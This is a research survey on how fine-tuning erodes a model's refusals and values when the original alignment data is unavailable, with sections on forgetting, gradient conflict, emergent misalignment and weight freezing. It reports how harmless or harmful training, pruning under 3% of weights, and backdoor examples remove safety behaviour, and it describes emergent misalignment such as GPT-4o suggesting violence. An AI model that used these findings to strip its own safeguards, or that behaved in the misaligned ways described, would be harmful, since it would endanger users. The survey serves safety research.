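# Preserving a model's prior values during fine-tuning when the original data is unavailable

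## What is to be preserved, and what does a fine-tuner have to work with?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or field. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general chat model on clinical notes. The model already behaves in ways the hospital wants to keep, such as refusing to help with a poisoning and admitting when it has no answer. Fine-tuning often erodes that behaviour, even when every new example is harmless. The obvious protection is to mix in some of the data that taught the behaviour, but most fine-tuners have never had that data, so researchers have looked for ways to preserve the behaviour without it.

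### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make chosen text more probable.

Developers train language models in stages. The Allen Institute for AI published all of the stages for its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the institute first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, the other towards long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text well but has had little training in how to treat a user.

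Post-training turned the base model into an assistant in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3, this stage used about 2.27 million prompts. The team then tuned the model on 200,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The final stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. The model wrote its own answers, a program or a second model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

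About 90,000 of the SFT prompts, or 4%, dealt with safety, and DeepSeek R1, another company's model, generated the answers to them. Safety prompts made up 6% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but had no safety category. Yet the model's score on safety tests rose across the three stages, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. Even with everything published, nobody could trace the model's good behaviour to a single file.

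Some of that behaviour may originate in pretraining. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite experiments in which changes to pretraining affected behaviour even though post-training was identical. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that text about AI in the pretraining data can make a model better or worse aligned.

When somebody else fine-tunes the finished model, they pick up where this process stopped and use the same machinery. In SFT, the loss for a prompt x with a given answer y is

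L(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where θ stands for the weights, and P_θ is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers this number. The sum runs over the new data only, meaning the examples of the task at hand. If a step also changes the model's answer to some unrelated prompt, the loss does not register it. All prompts pass through the same weights, so side effects of this kind are hard to avoid, though why they should reach refusals in particular needs its own explanation.

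A small amount of data can change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide, written for Amazon's own models, recommends thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task.

### What counts as a value

"Values" here means regularities in what a model does, with no claim about an inner life. They are part of its prior behaviour, which is everything the model did before fine-tuning and should continue to do. Researchers measure refusals most, such as when the model declines to help someone make a working explosive. Values also include honesty, which covers both not asserting falsehoods and admitting ignorance.

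*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, truthfulness and helpfulness as the properties to preserve. It also counts commonsense reasoning as a safety behaviour, but that seems to fit better under prior capability, meaning the model's scores on general skills that the fine-tuning was not meant to change.

Their list omits character, which includes a model's tone, its patience, how it describes itself, and whether it holds to a position when a user pushes back. Developers may train parts of it on very little data. For example, Olmo 3's SFT mix contained more than two million prompts, of which 290 were about the model's identity. If fine-tuning undoes that part of the training, the fine-tuner will have trouble detecting the loss with a standard benchmark.

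Fine-tuning should also preserve how the model behaves in cases it was never trained on. No dataset covers every request, so a developer relies on the model to generalize from its examples. For instance, a law firm's fine-tuned model might be asked to backdate a contract. Even if no training example mentioned backdating, the firm still wants the answer the original model would have given. This kind of generalization is arguably what people care about most when they talk about values, and tests made of blatantly harmful requests may reveal little about it.

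### Measuring what changed

A fine-tuner who lacks the original data still has the original model. Fine-tuners usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, and compare the new model with that copy. Storing the copy takes only memory or disk space. The fine-tuner can run it on any prompt and compute the exact probability it assigns to any answer.

KL divergence is the standard measure of the gap between the two models. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the divergence from P to Q is the sum of P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

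Suppose a model refused a certain harmful request 98% of the time before fine-tuning and refuses it 60% of the time afterwards. Treat the answer as having two outcomes, refusing and complying:

- From old to new: 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.60) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.40) ≈ 0.481 − 0.060 ≈ 0.42 nats.
- From new to old: 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.98) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.02) ≈ −0.294 + 1.198 ≈ 0.90 nats.

Compliance has become twenty times as likely. The old-to-new calculation weights that increase by only 0.02, because the old model almost never complied, while the new-to-old calculation weights it by 0.40. A penalty based on the new-to-old calculation therefore responds more strongly when a model starts doing something it almost never did before.

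Real measurements cover whole vocabularies and many prompts, so their size is not comparable with this example. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples, chosen in three ways, and found divergences from the aligned originals of between 0.06 and 0.25. Within each model, the choice of examples that produced more divergence also produced more harmful answers. This pattern did not hold between models, so a KL figure is a poor guide to safety unless one knows which model it came from. Llama 3.1 at a divergence of 0.14 gave harmful answers to 15.1% of the test prompts, while Qwen 2.5 at 0.17 did so for 5.8%.

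That percentage is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer. Papers also call it attack success rate or harmful score. It depends on which prompts are used and how the answers are judged. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) takes prompts from four public safety datasets and flags unsafe answers with a guardrail model, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same five harmless tasks, the average rate was 0.95% for OLMo 2 and 45.54% for Mistral. These rates are hard to interpret without each model's rate before fine-tuning.

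A model that refuses everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero, so researchers also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes tests that pair a request the model should decline with a similar, legitimate one it should complete. In an example from Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), an analyst asks for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident and then asks how to cause such an accident.

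### Who has the original data

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most publicly released models come without their training code or datasets, even though people often call them open source. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) discusses one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has a permissive licence although the information about its training is closed.

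Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases for replicable pretraining data. None of the 27 open-weight releases met their criterion. All 14 fully open releases did, but this is partly true by definition, since access to data helped decide which group a release belonged to. The audit leaves out post-training data, which matters more to a fine-tuner worried about refusals. Fang and colleagues say that developers rarely disclose alignment data even when they release the weights. Of the four model families they tested, only OLMo 2 came with its own alignment data.

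*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers each year on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with training data among the weakest areas. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* site adds that companies have tended to be opaque about copyright, licences and personal information in their data. These are also plausible reasons to keep a dataset private.

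Olmo is the best-known exception. Ettinger and colleagues also name Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus as fully open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with all its training datasets, including the SFT mixture and the preference pairs. Outsiders can use data like this to repeat the original training, and *WildTrace* (2026) reran supervised, preference and reinforcement training on Olmo 3's published sets. Someone fine-tuning one of these models can mix the old examples back in. The open models also help people fine-tuning other models, because researchers can use them to compare a substitute for the original data with the original.

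The typical fine-tuner is a company building a legitimate product. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and simple low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable matrix product to frozen weights. Performance on the target tasks improved, but other capabilities deteriorated. The company now starts from an open-weight model and trains it much more extensively on its own material. Such a company has full control of the weights but, unless it picked one of the few fully open models, has none of the developer's training data.

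A provider that fine-tunes its own model for customers has much more to work with. Amazon's Nova Forge, generally available since December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025), lets customers mix their examples with data Amazon used to fine-tune its Nova models. Customers set the percentages in a configuration file. One sample file in the AWS guide draws half the mix from the customer and half from Amazon, with 1% of Amazon's half coming from a "responsible AI" category.

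AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) reports the effect of blending Amazon's data with the customer's. Training on customer data alone raised the score on the customer's task by 17 points but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 0.75 to 0.47. When Amazon's data made up a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.74 and the gain on the task fell to 12 points. The MMLU figures measure prior capability and don't show whether the model's refusals changed. AWS warns that customisation can affect safety and leaves the testing to the customer.

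Other providers check the fine-tuned model. OpenAI tests each one by category of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers fail. Microsoft screens the training data as well. However, OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. A hosted service also doesn't necessarily include the model developer's data. Tinker's customers, for example, supply their own examples, code and rewards, and the service runs the training (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026).

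### Four levels of "data-free"

Papers that promise to work without the original data differ a good deal in what they use instead. It helps to sort them by what the step that protects the old behaviour consumes:

1. Weights only. The protective step uses no examples of any kind. Averaging the weights of the old and new models would qualify.
2. Weights plus new data. The step may also read the examples for the new task. Bach and colleagues work at this level. They compute how hard each new example would push on the weights, then train on those near the median and leave out the hardest pushers. They need no safety examples.
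3. Weights and new data, plus public or model-written prompts. These prompts are proxy data, a stand-in for the original data. The reference model can answer them, and its answers become something for the new model to match.
4. All of these, plus an outside judge or a safety dataset. Some source other than the old model now helps decide what a good answer is.

The levels describe only training, because a fair test of the result requires harmful prompts and a judge at every level. For some methods, the level depends on the implementation. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, uses Fisher information, which estimates how much each weight influences the outputs over a set of inputs, so its level depends on where those inputs come from.

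Moving from level three to level four changes the goal as well as the resources required. Up to level three the old model is the only standard, so a method that works perfectly will reproduce the old model's faults as well as its virtues. At level four a method can correct the old model, for better or worse. The system that Fang and colleagues built belongs at level four because a separate guardrail model picks out unsafe answers for revision, although the model being trained writes its own safety prompts and answers them, as at level three. They discuss one answer in which Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, and they treat it as a lapse that training should fix. A novelist would probably call the corrected model over-cautious, and in any case it would no longer do what the original did.

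## Why does training on harmless data change how a model treats harmful requests?

Most later work on this question builds on an experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models that rarely complied with harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. For Llama, they used the officially recommended settings of one pass through the data, a batch size of 128 (the number of examples used for each weight update) and a learning rate of 0.00002 (which scales the size of each update).

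Each model then answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with only the 5s counted as harmful. Training on Alpaca raised Llama's harmful-response rate from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on Dolly raised the rates to 12.1% for Llama and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama's from 0% to 18.8%. Safety declined unevenly across types of request, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

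Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that the new data may have led them to favour helpfulness over caution. Researchers have since proposed more specific mechanisms, but their results don't all agree.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a network learns something new. A dataset of recipes and summaries contains no examples of refusing, so a model fine-tuned on it can start to refuse less often. But the model usually keeps its grammar, so refusals must be easier to lose than most of what a model has learned.

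Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a chat model's weights. At a certain level of noise, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, while its scores for following instructions declined only slowly. The noise contained no information about any task, so changing the weights was enough to remove the refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists two explanations that researchers have given for this fragility: alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and it depends on a small part of the weights.

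A model that forgets during fine-tuning may also drift back towards its pretrained version. Bach and colleagues sorted harmless examples by how strongly each pushes on the weights, and measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned models and their pretrained versions. Models trained on the examples that push hardest lost more safety than those trained on moderate examples, and were also closer to their pretrained versions. The divergence was 0.51 compared with 0.68 for Llama 3.1, and 0.14 compared with 0.18 for Qwen 2.5.

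Bach and colleagues connect this with the elasticity theory, which holds that the enormous pretraining corpus pulls on a model more strongly than the small alignment dataset does. They tested this directly by checking whether the training examples that change the model's behaviour most also move its weights back towards their pretrained values. They found a modest tendency in the final layers and none in the middle ones, which gives the theory some support but is far from proving it.

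Kim and colleagues also report that replaying safety examples during fine-tuning lowered the harmful-response rate. This is consistent with forgetting, but extra training on refusals would probably help whatever the cause.

### Conflict and similarity

If drift were the whole explanation, it should matter little which harmless examples a fine-tuner uses. In fact it can matter a great deal. Suppose the model takes one training step on an example z. The loss on some other example z′ then changes by approximately

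ΔL(z′) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇L lists how the loss responds to each weight. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning z also helps with z′. If they point in opposing directions, learning z makes z′ worse. When z is a harmless example and z′ is a refusal, this opposition is called gradient conflict.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used gradients to rank harmless examples by how much training on them should weaken a model's refusals. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in the paper's test. It gave them to 13% of requests after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, 66.5% after training on the 100 highest-ranked, and 3.8% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. When the ranking was based on the model's internal states instead, training on the highest-ranked examples raised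 the rate to 71%. Lists, bullet points and mathematics were common among the damaging examples.

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also proposes that a few outliers in a harmless dataset do disproportionate damage to a model's safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even updates that initially avoid the safety-sensitive directions may stop avoiding them as training proceeds.

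Another explanation is that refusals weaken more when the original alignment data resemble the later fine-tuning data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests this by aligning base models on safety examples that are either similar or dissimilar to the later fine-tuning task. After fine-tuning, the models aligned on similar data had harmful-response rates up to 10.33 percentage points higher than those aligned on dissimilar data. The paper suggests that refusals learned from a narrow range of data are easier to overwrite with more data from the same range.

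A result from Kim and colleagues doesn't fit this theory well. Of the three datasets they tried, Orca, a collection of instructions with detailed answers, was the most similar to a public safety dataset. Yet Llama 2 gave harmful answers to at most 0.19% of requests after training on Orca, compared with 15.96% for Dolly and 18.46% for Alpaca. This is a weak test of the theory, because the similarity scores were all tiny and the safety dataset was not the one used to align Llama 2. But a fine-tuner who lacks the original data can only run this kind of test.

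### Does the model still recognise harm?

A model that complies with a harmful request may no longer recognise it as harmful, or it may recognise the harm but fail to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They propose that alignment teaches a model to connect its existing internal representation of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this connection in the last few layers.

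The experiments used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the released model, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on 10,000. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the released Llama's harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, and raised the rate for the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples from 0% to 59.6%. Qwen's three versions ended between 63.6% and 72.4%.

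The team looked for the cause in three ways:

- **Sensitivity of the weights.** Using Fisher information, they estimated how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small weight changes in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer. For a science quiz, the corresponding rise was 1.2-fold.
- **Reading the layers.** They converted the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, a technique known as the logit lens. The score for refusing still rose through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but the score for complying rose earlier and finished higher.
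- **Swapping states.** They copied internal states from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusing and complying, and copies at earlier layers did less.

The second result is the most persuasive because it shows that the refusal signal survived but was outweighed. The 96.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, since the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token. The rise in sensitivity may partly be an effect of refusals becoming less probable, which tends to increase this estimate. Guo and colleagues also found that starting each answer with an apology cut one model's rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing its weights. That fits their account, though an apology would steer most language models towards refusing.

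Guo and colleagues call gradient conflict a sufficient but not a necessary cause of the collapse in refusals. When they trained the three Llama versions on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest for conflict, the harmful-response rates were still 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the lowest-ranked examples gave rates of 61.8% to 70.6%.

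This is far from the 3.8% that He and colleagues got from their lowest-ranked examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The models were different, but the rankings may explain more of the gap. He and colleagues found that a ranking had to be based on refusals as well as harmful answers. When they used harmful answers alone, their lowest-ranked examples produced a rate of 53.1%. The first ranking that Guo and colleagues describe also uses harmful answers alone, so its "low-conflict" examples may have conflicted with refusals. Their second method provides separate evidence, but the case against gradient conflict is weaker than the paper suggests.

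### How much of the loss comes from careless training?

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps. Smaller and steadier updates preserved more refusals, and extra passes through the data made up for the slower learning. The best combination cut the harmful-response rate from 15.96% to 4.62%, while the score for following instructions rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the harmful-response rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the instruction score dropped slightly.

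Averaging the weights over the course of training helped further. The method keeps a second set of weights, θ̄, and updates it after each step t:

θ̄ₜ = a θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) θₜ

Here θₜ stands for the weights in training and a is a number between 0 and 1. The method needs no safety data, and the averaged model's harmful-response rate was 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca. Under the formula, at a = 0.25, the value Kim and colleagues judged the best compromise, the original weights contribute less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. Their claim that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model is therefore hard to accept as it stands. The benefit may come from the smoothing itself, or the implementation may differ from the formula.

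These rates come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the model then helps. When GPT-4o rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, the mean scores for Dolly fell in the same order, from 1.59 with ordinary training to 1.34 with better settings and 1.02 with averaging.

On these figures, better settings removed roughly 70% of the damage from Dolly and a little over half from Alpaca. But careless training can't explain all the damage in the 2023 experiment. Qi and colleagues used the recommended settings for Llama, with a much larger batch than in Kim and colleagues' baseline, and still measured 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the results worse.

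The routing experiments look more vulnerable to this criticism. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times the one recommended for Llama 2, with small batches and five passes over the data. Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to chance. A company that tested its model's general skills would not have released it. With low-rank adapters, the rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples, but it rose to 44.8% after 5,000.

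Better training settings also reduce the damage in newer models, but more of it remains than in older ones. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, tuning the settings lowered the rate of harmful responses from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. When Bach and colleagues trained on 3,000 random Dolly examples at the lower learning rate of 0.00002, harmful responses rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen 2.5.

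Fine-tuners normally choose settings by how well the model does the new task, and Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained low-rank adapters on four tasks with checkable answers, kept the most accurate version for each task, and sent it 1,840 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged as harmful.

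| Model | Before | School maths | Science reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True/false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. The two largest increases, for Qwen on multiple-choice science, are at least partly measurement error. Models trained to reply with a single letter also answered harmful prompts that way, and the classifier often flagged the letter as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harm tended to rise in the first passes through the data and then fall, but they could not explain why.

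The choice of test prompts can change whether a model appears safer or less safe after fine-tuning. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same model became substantially less safe after training adapters on the same dataset.

Aggressive training is probably a major cause of the largest collapses, while careful training leaves a loss that ranges from nothing to more than ten percentage points. The newer models in these experiments all have about eight billion weights or fewer, and much larger ones may behave differently.

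### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tuner who trains a model on bad answers, perhaps without knowing they are bad, can also cause a different kind of failure called emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of flawed examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

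Under their definition, the harmful behaviour must appear on prompts outside the field of the training data, its content must also lie outside that field, and it must not be merely a loss of competence. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice does not meet the definition just by giving more bad medical advice.

A model that loses its refusal behavior is more likely to comply with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may give harmful answers to innocent questions, which tests made only of harmful requests can miss.

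The two failures also seem to depend on different features of the data. For 12 of their 13 flawed datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model with the same prompts and settings but good answers. These controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so it depended on the content of the answers and not on further training alone. This does not quite rule out forgetting, because an aligned model assigns lower probability to bad answers, so training on them may change its weights more.

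*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats emergent misalignment as an erosion of earlier alignment. If erosion simply returned a model to its pretrained state, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should behave alike. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness. All seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model, and the average correlation across questions was only 0.30. Fine-tuning may have restored some of the pretrained model's behavior, but the flawed data also changed the models in other ways.

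Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers written by people. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly unaffected controls. Other researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a harmful persona that the model learned in pretraining, or to the intentions that the flawed examples imply. Existing defences reduce emergent misalignment but do not eliminate it.

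The amount of training also matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code for 40 steps gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Stopping at step 8 preserved its performance on the coding task and kept those other answers aligned. When stopping early reduced performance somewhat, models that had made 75% to 87% of the possible progress on their task were still aligned.

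## Does freezing some of the weights keep the behaviour they carry?

Stopping early keeps every weight fairly close to its starting value. With freezing, the fine-tuner holds some weights at exactly their starting values and trains the rest as usual, hoping that the frozen weights are the ones that produce refusals.

The procedure itself is simple. The fine-tuner picks whole layers or individual weights and gives each weight θᵢ a mask mᵢ, which is 0 for frozen weights and 1 for all others. Every training step then becomes

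θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ gᵢ

where η is again the learning rate and gᵢ the gradient for that weight. Frozen weights never move, so at the end they still match the reference model's. The hard part is deciding which weights to freeze.

### Finding the weights

One kind of search compares the model's internal states on harmful and ordinary prompts. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* uses this comparison to find a short run of middle layers where the states for the two kinds of prompt begin to differ. It then determines where the run starts and ends by scaling the weights in that region and measuring how over-refusal changes. *Surgery* (2026) lists these "safety layers" as layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and layers 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B.

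A second approach is probing, or training a simple classifier to predict something from a layer's internal state. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used two probes on each layer of a 3-billion-weight and a 7-billion-weight model, one for whether a prompt was harmful and one for whether the model would refuse it. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness probe still scored 0.98, but the refusal probe's score had collapsed. A fine-tuner who froze the layers where harm is easiest to detect might be protecting an ability that fine-tuning would have left intact.

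*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. The researchers measured how well a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.946 to 0.976 on aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 on their base models, which had no safety training. Most of the ability to tell the prompts apart therefore seems to come from pretraining.

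Pruning offers a third way, which is to estimate what the model would lose without each weight. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight by

|wᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ|

which approximates how much the loss on a given answer would change if the weight were zero. They computed this once for refusals of harmful prompts and once for answers to ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. When they skipped the subtraction and deleted the top-ranked weights for refusals, Llama 2's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. With the subtraction, deleting under 3% of the weights removed nearly all its refusals and left accuracy above 0.5. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of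 LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also protect safety neurons by separating them from what they call foundation neurons.

The remaining search method is patching, the state-swapping that Guo and colleagues used on the last layers. Lee and colleagues copied one layer's state from the old model into a damaged one at every token of the answer, and looked for the shallowest layer where this restored refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate jumped from at most 5% when they copied at layer 12 to between 77% and 91% at layer 15. This search needs a damaged model, so a fine-tuner would have to train once without protection and then start again.

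Freezing weights takes no data, but all of these searches for the weights to freeze use harmful prompts. The prompts can be public, and the old model can write the refusals itself, as it did for Wei and colleagues, so the method is at level three of the four levels of "data-free". Searching with only harmful requests also limits the result to refusals, since there is no reason to expect such a search to find the weights behind a model's honesty or character.

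The selection also depends on which harmful prompts the fine-tuner uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran each of four published searches with ten different sets of prompts. They measured overlap as the number of weights in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one. For most settings the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, and for one search on Mistral it was 0.01. Removing weights that also mattered for harmless prompts lowered the overlap further. They could not reproduce the safety-layers search.

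Ten-way agreement is a demanding standard. For the top 1% of Llama 2's weights by Wei and colleagues' score, the overlap was 0.29, far more than chance would produce, so the searches do find something real. But a fine-tuner who runs one search would get a quite different selection with another set of prompts. Different search methods also give different results. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scaled the attention weights of each layer of Llama 3 and chose layer 13, just outside the published band of layers 6 to 12.

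### Why a frozen layer can still behave differently

A frozen layer computes the same function as before, but that guarantees the same output only if it gets the same input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers are connected through a running internal state called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own result to it:

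hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which the next layer reads. Suppose a fine-tuner freezes layers 6 to 12 and trains the rest. Layers 0 to 5 now add something different to the stream, so layer 6 receives different input. Even if the frozen layers still add a signal towards refusing, layers 13 and above can add a larger one towards complying. That would produce the outweighed refusal signal that Guo and colleagues found.

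*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) tested how much these connections matter. The first experiment took a small image classifier trained to recognise objects and trained it to recognise digits. Aguilar froze 70% of its units and cut every connection from trainable units into frozen ones, so that training could not disturb the frozen units' inputs. The network kept 57% accuracy on the old task, compared with 33% for gentle training of all the weights, and learned the digits about as well. When the connections were left in place, freezing carefully chosen units preserved less of the old performance than freezing a random selection.

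Nobody can easily make the same cuts in a language model, because the residual stream links everything. For that case Aguilar proposes freezing the weights whose movement would disturb later computation most. For a weight that connects input j to output i, the score is

πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² · E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared size of the input and rᵢ² estimates how strongly the rest of the block amplifies a change in the output. Twelve short English prompts are enough to compute it, with no labels and no harmful requests.

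Aguilar then taught Qwen3 1.7B 150 invented facts, at a learning rate chosen to put heavy stress on its old abilities, and recorded the worst of its scores on three multiple-choice tests:

| What stayed frozen | Worst score on old tests |
|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 0.577 |
| Nothing | 0.263 |
| All attention weights | 0.356 |
| Attention, plus a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 |
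| Attention, plus the 35% with the highest scores | 0.502 |

Guessing would score about 0.25. All four fine-tuned models learned about 99% of the new facts, so the gains didn't come from learning less. Choosing the weights by Fisher information worked about equally well, scoring 0.511. These results are good evidence that partial freezing preserves prior capability even when the inputs to the frozen weights can shift. Aguilar did not test refusals.

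### What happened to refusals

The first results on refusals were encouraging. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing the safety layers preserved refusals far better than full fine-tuning did, with no loss on the new task. The fine-tuning data were ordinary instructions and "backdoor" examples, which plant a hidden trigger in the model.

Wei and colleagues had already found much less benefit from freezing individual weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights that ranked highest for safety. With ten examples, freezing 48% of the weights lowered the harmful-response rate from 53% to 34%, and freezing 67% lowered it to 23%. With 100 examples, freezing 67% lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%.

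These starting rates are much higher than the 13% that He and colleagues measured for the same model with 100 random Alpaca examples. Wei and colleagues used keyword matching, which may explain some of the gap, and their training was probably harsher. Their experiment shows that freezing cannot protect a model from that kind of training, but it is weaker evidence about whether freezing helps when the fine-tuner starts with sensible settings.

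Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough test, on six models from four families. They froze every layer from the bottom up to the depth that patching had identified, then trained the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. Because nothing beneath the frozen layers is trained, they receive exactly the same input as before for the same text, and only the layers above can interfere with the behaviour they carry.

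That was enough to remove the refusals. The table gives the ranges over three training runs. The last two columns show how many answers the classifier Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refused before | Refused after, with freezing | Unsafe without freezing | Unsafe with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
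| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
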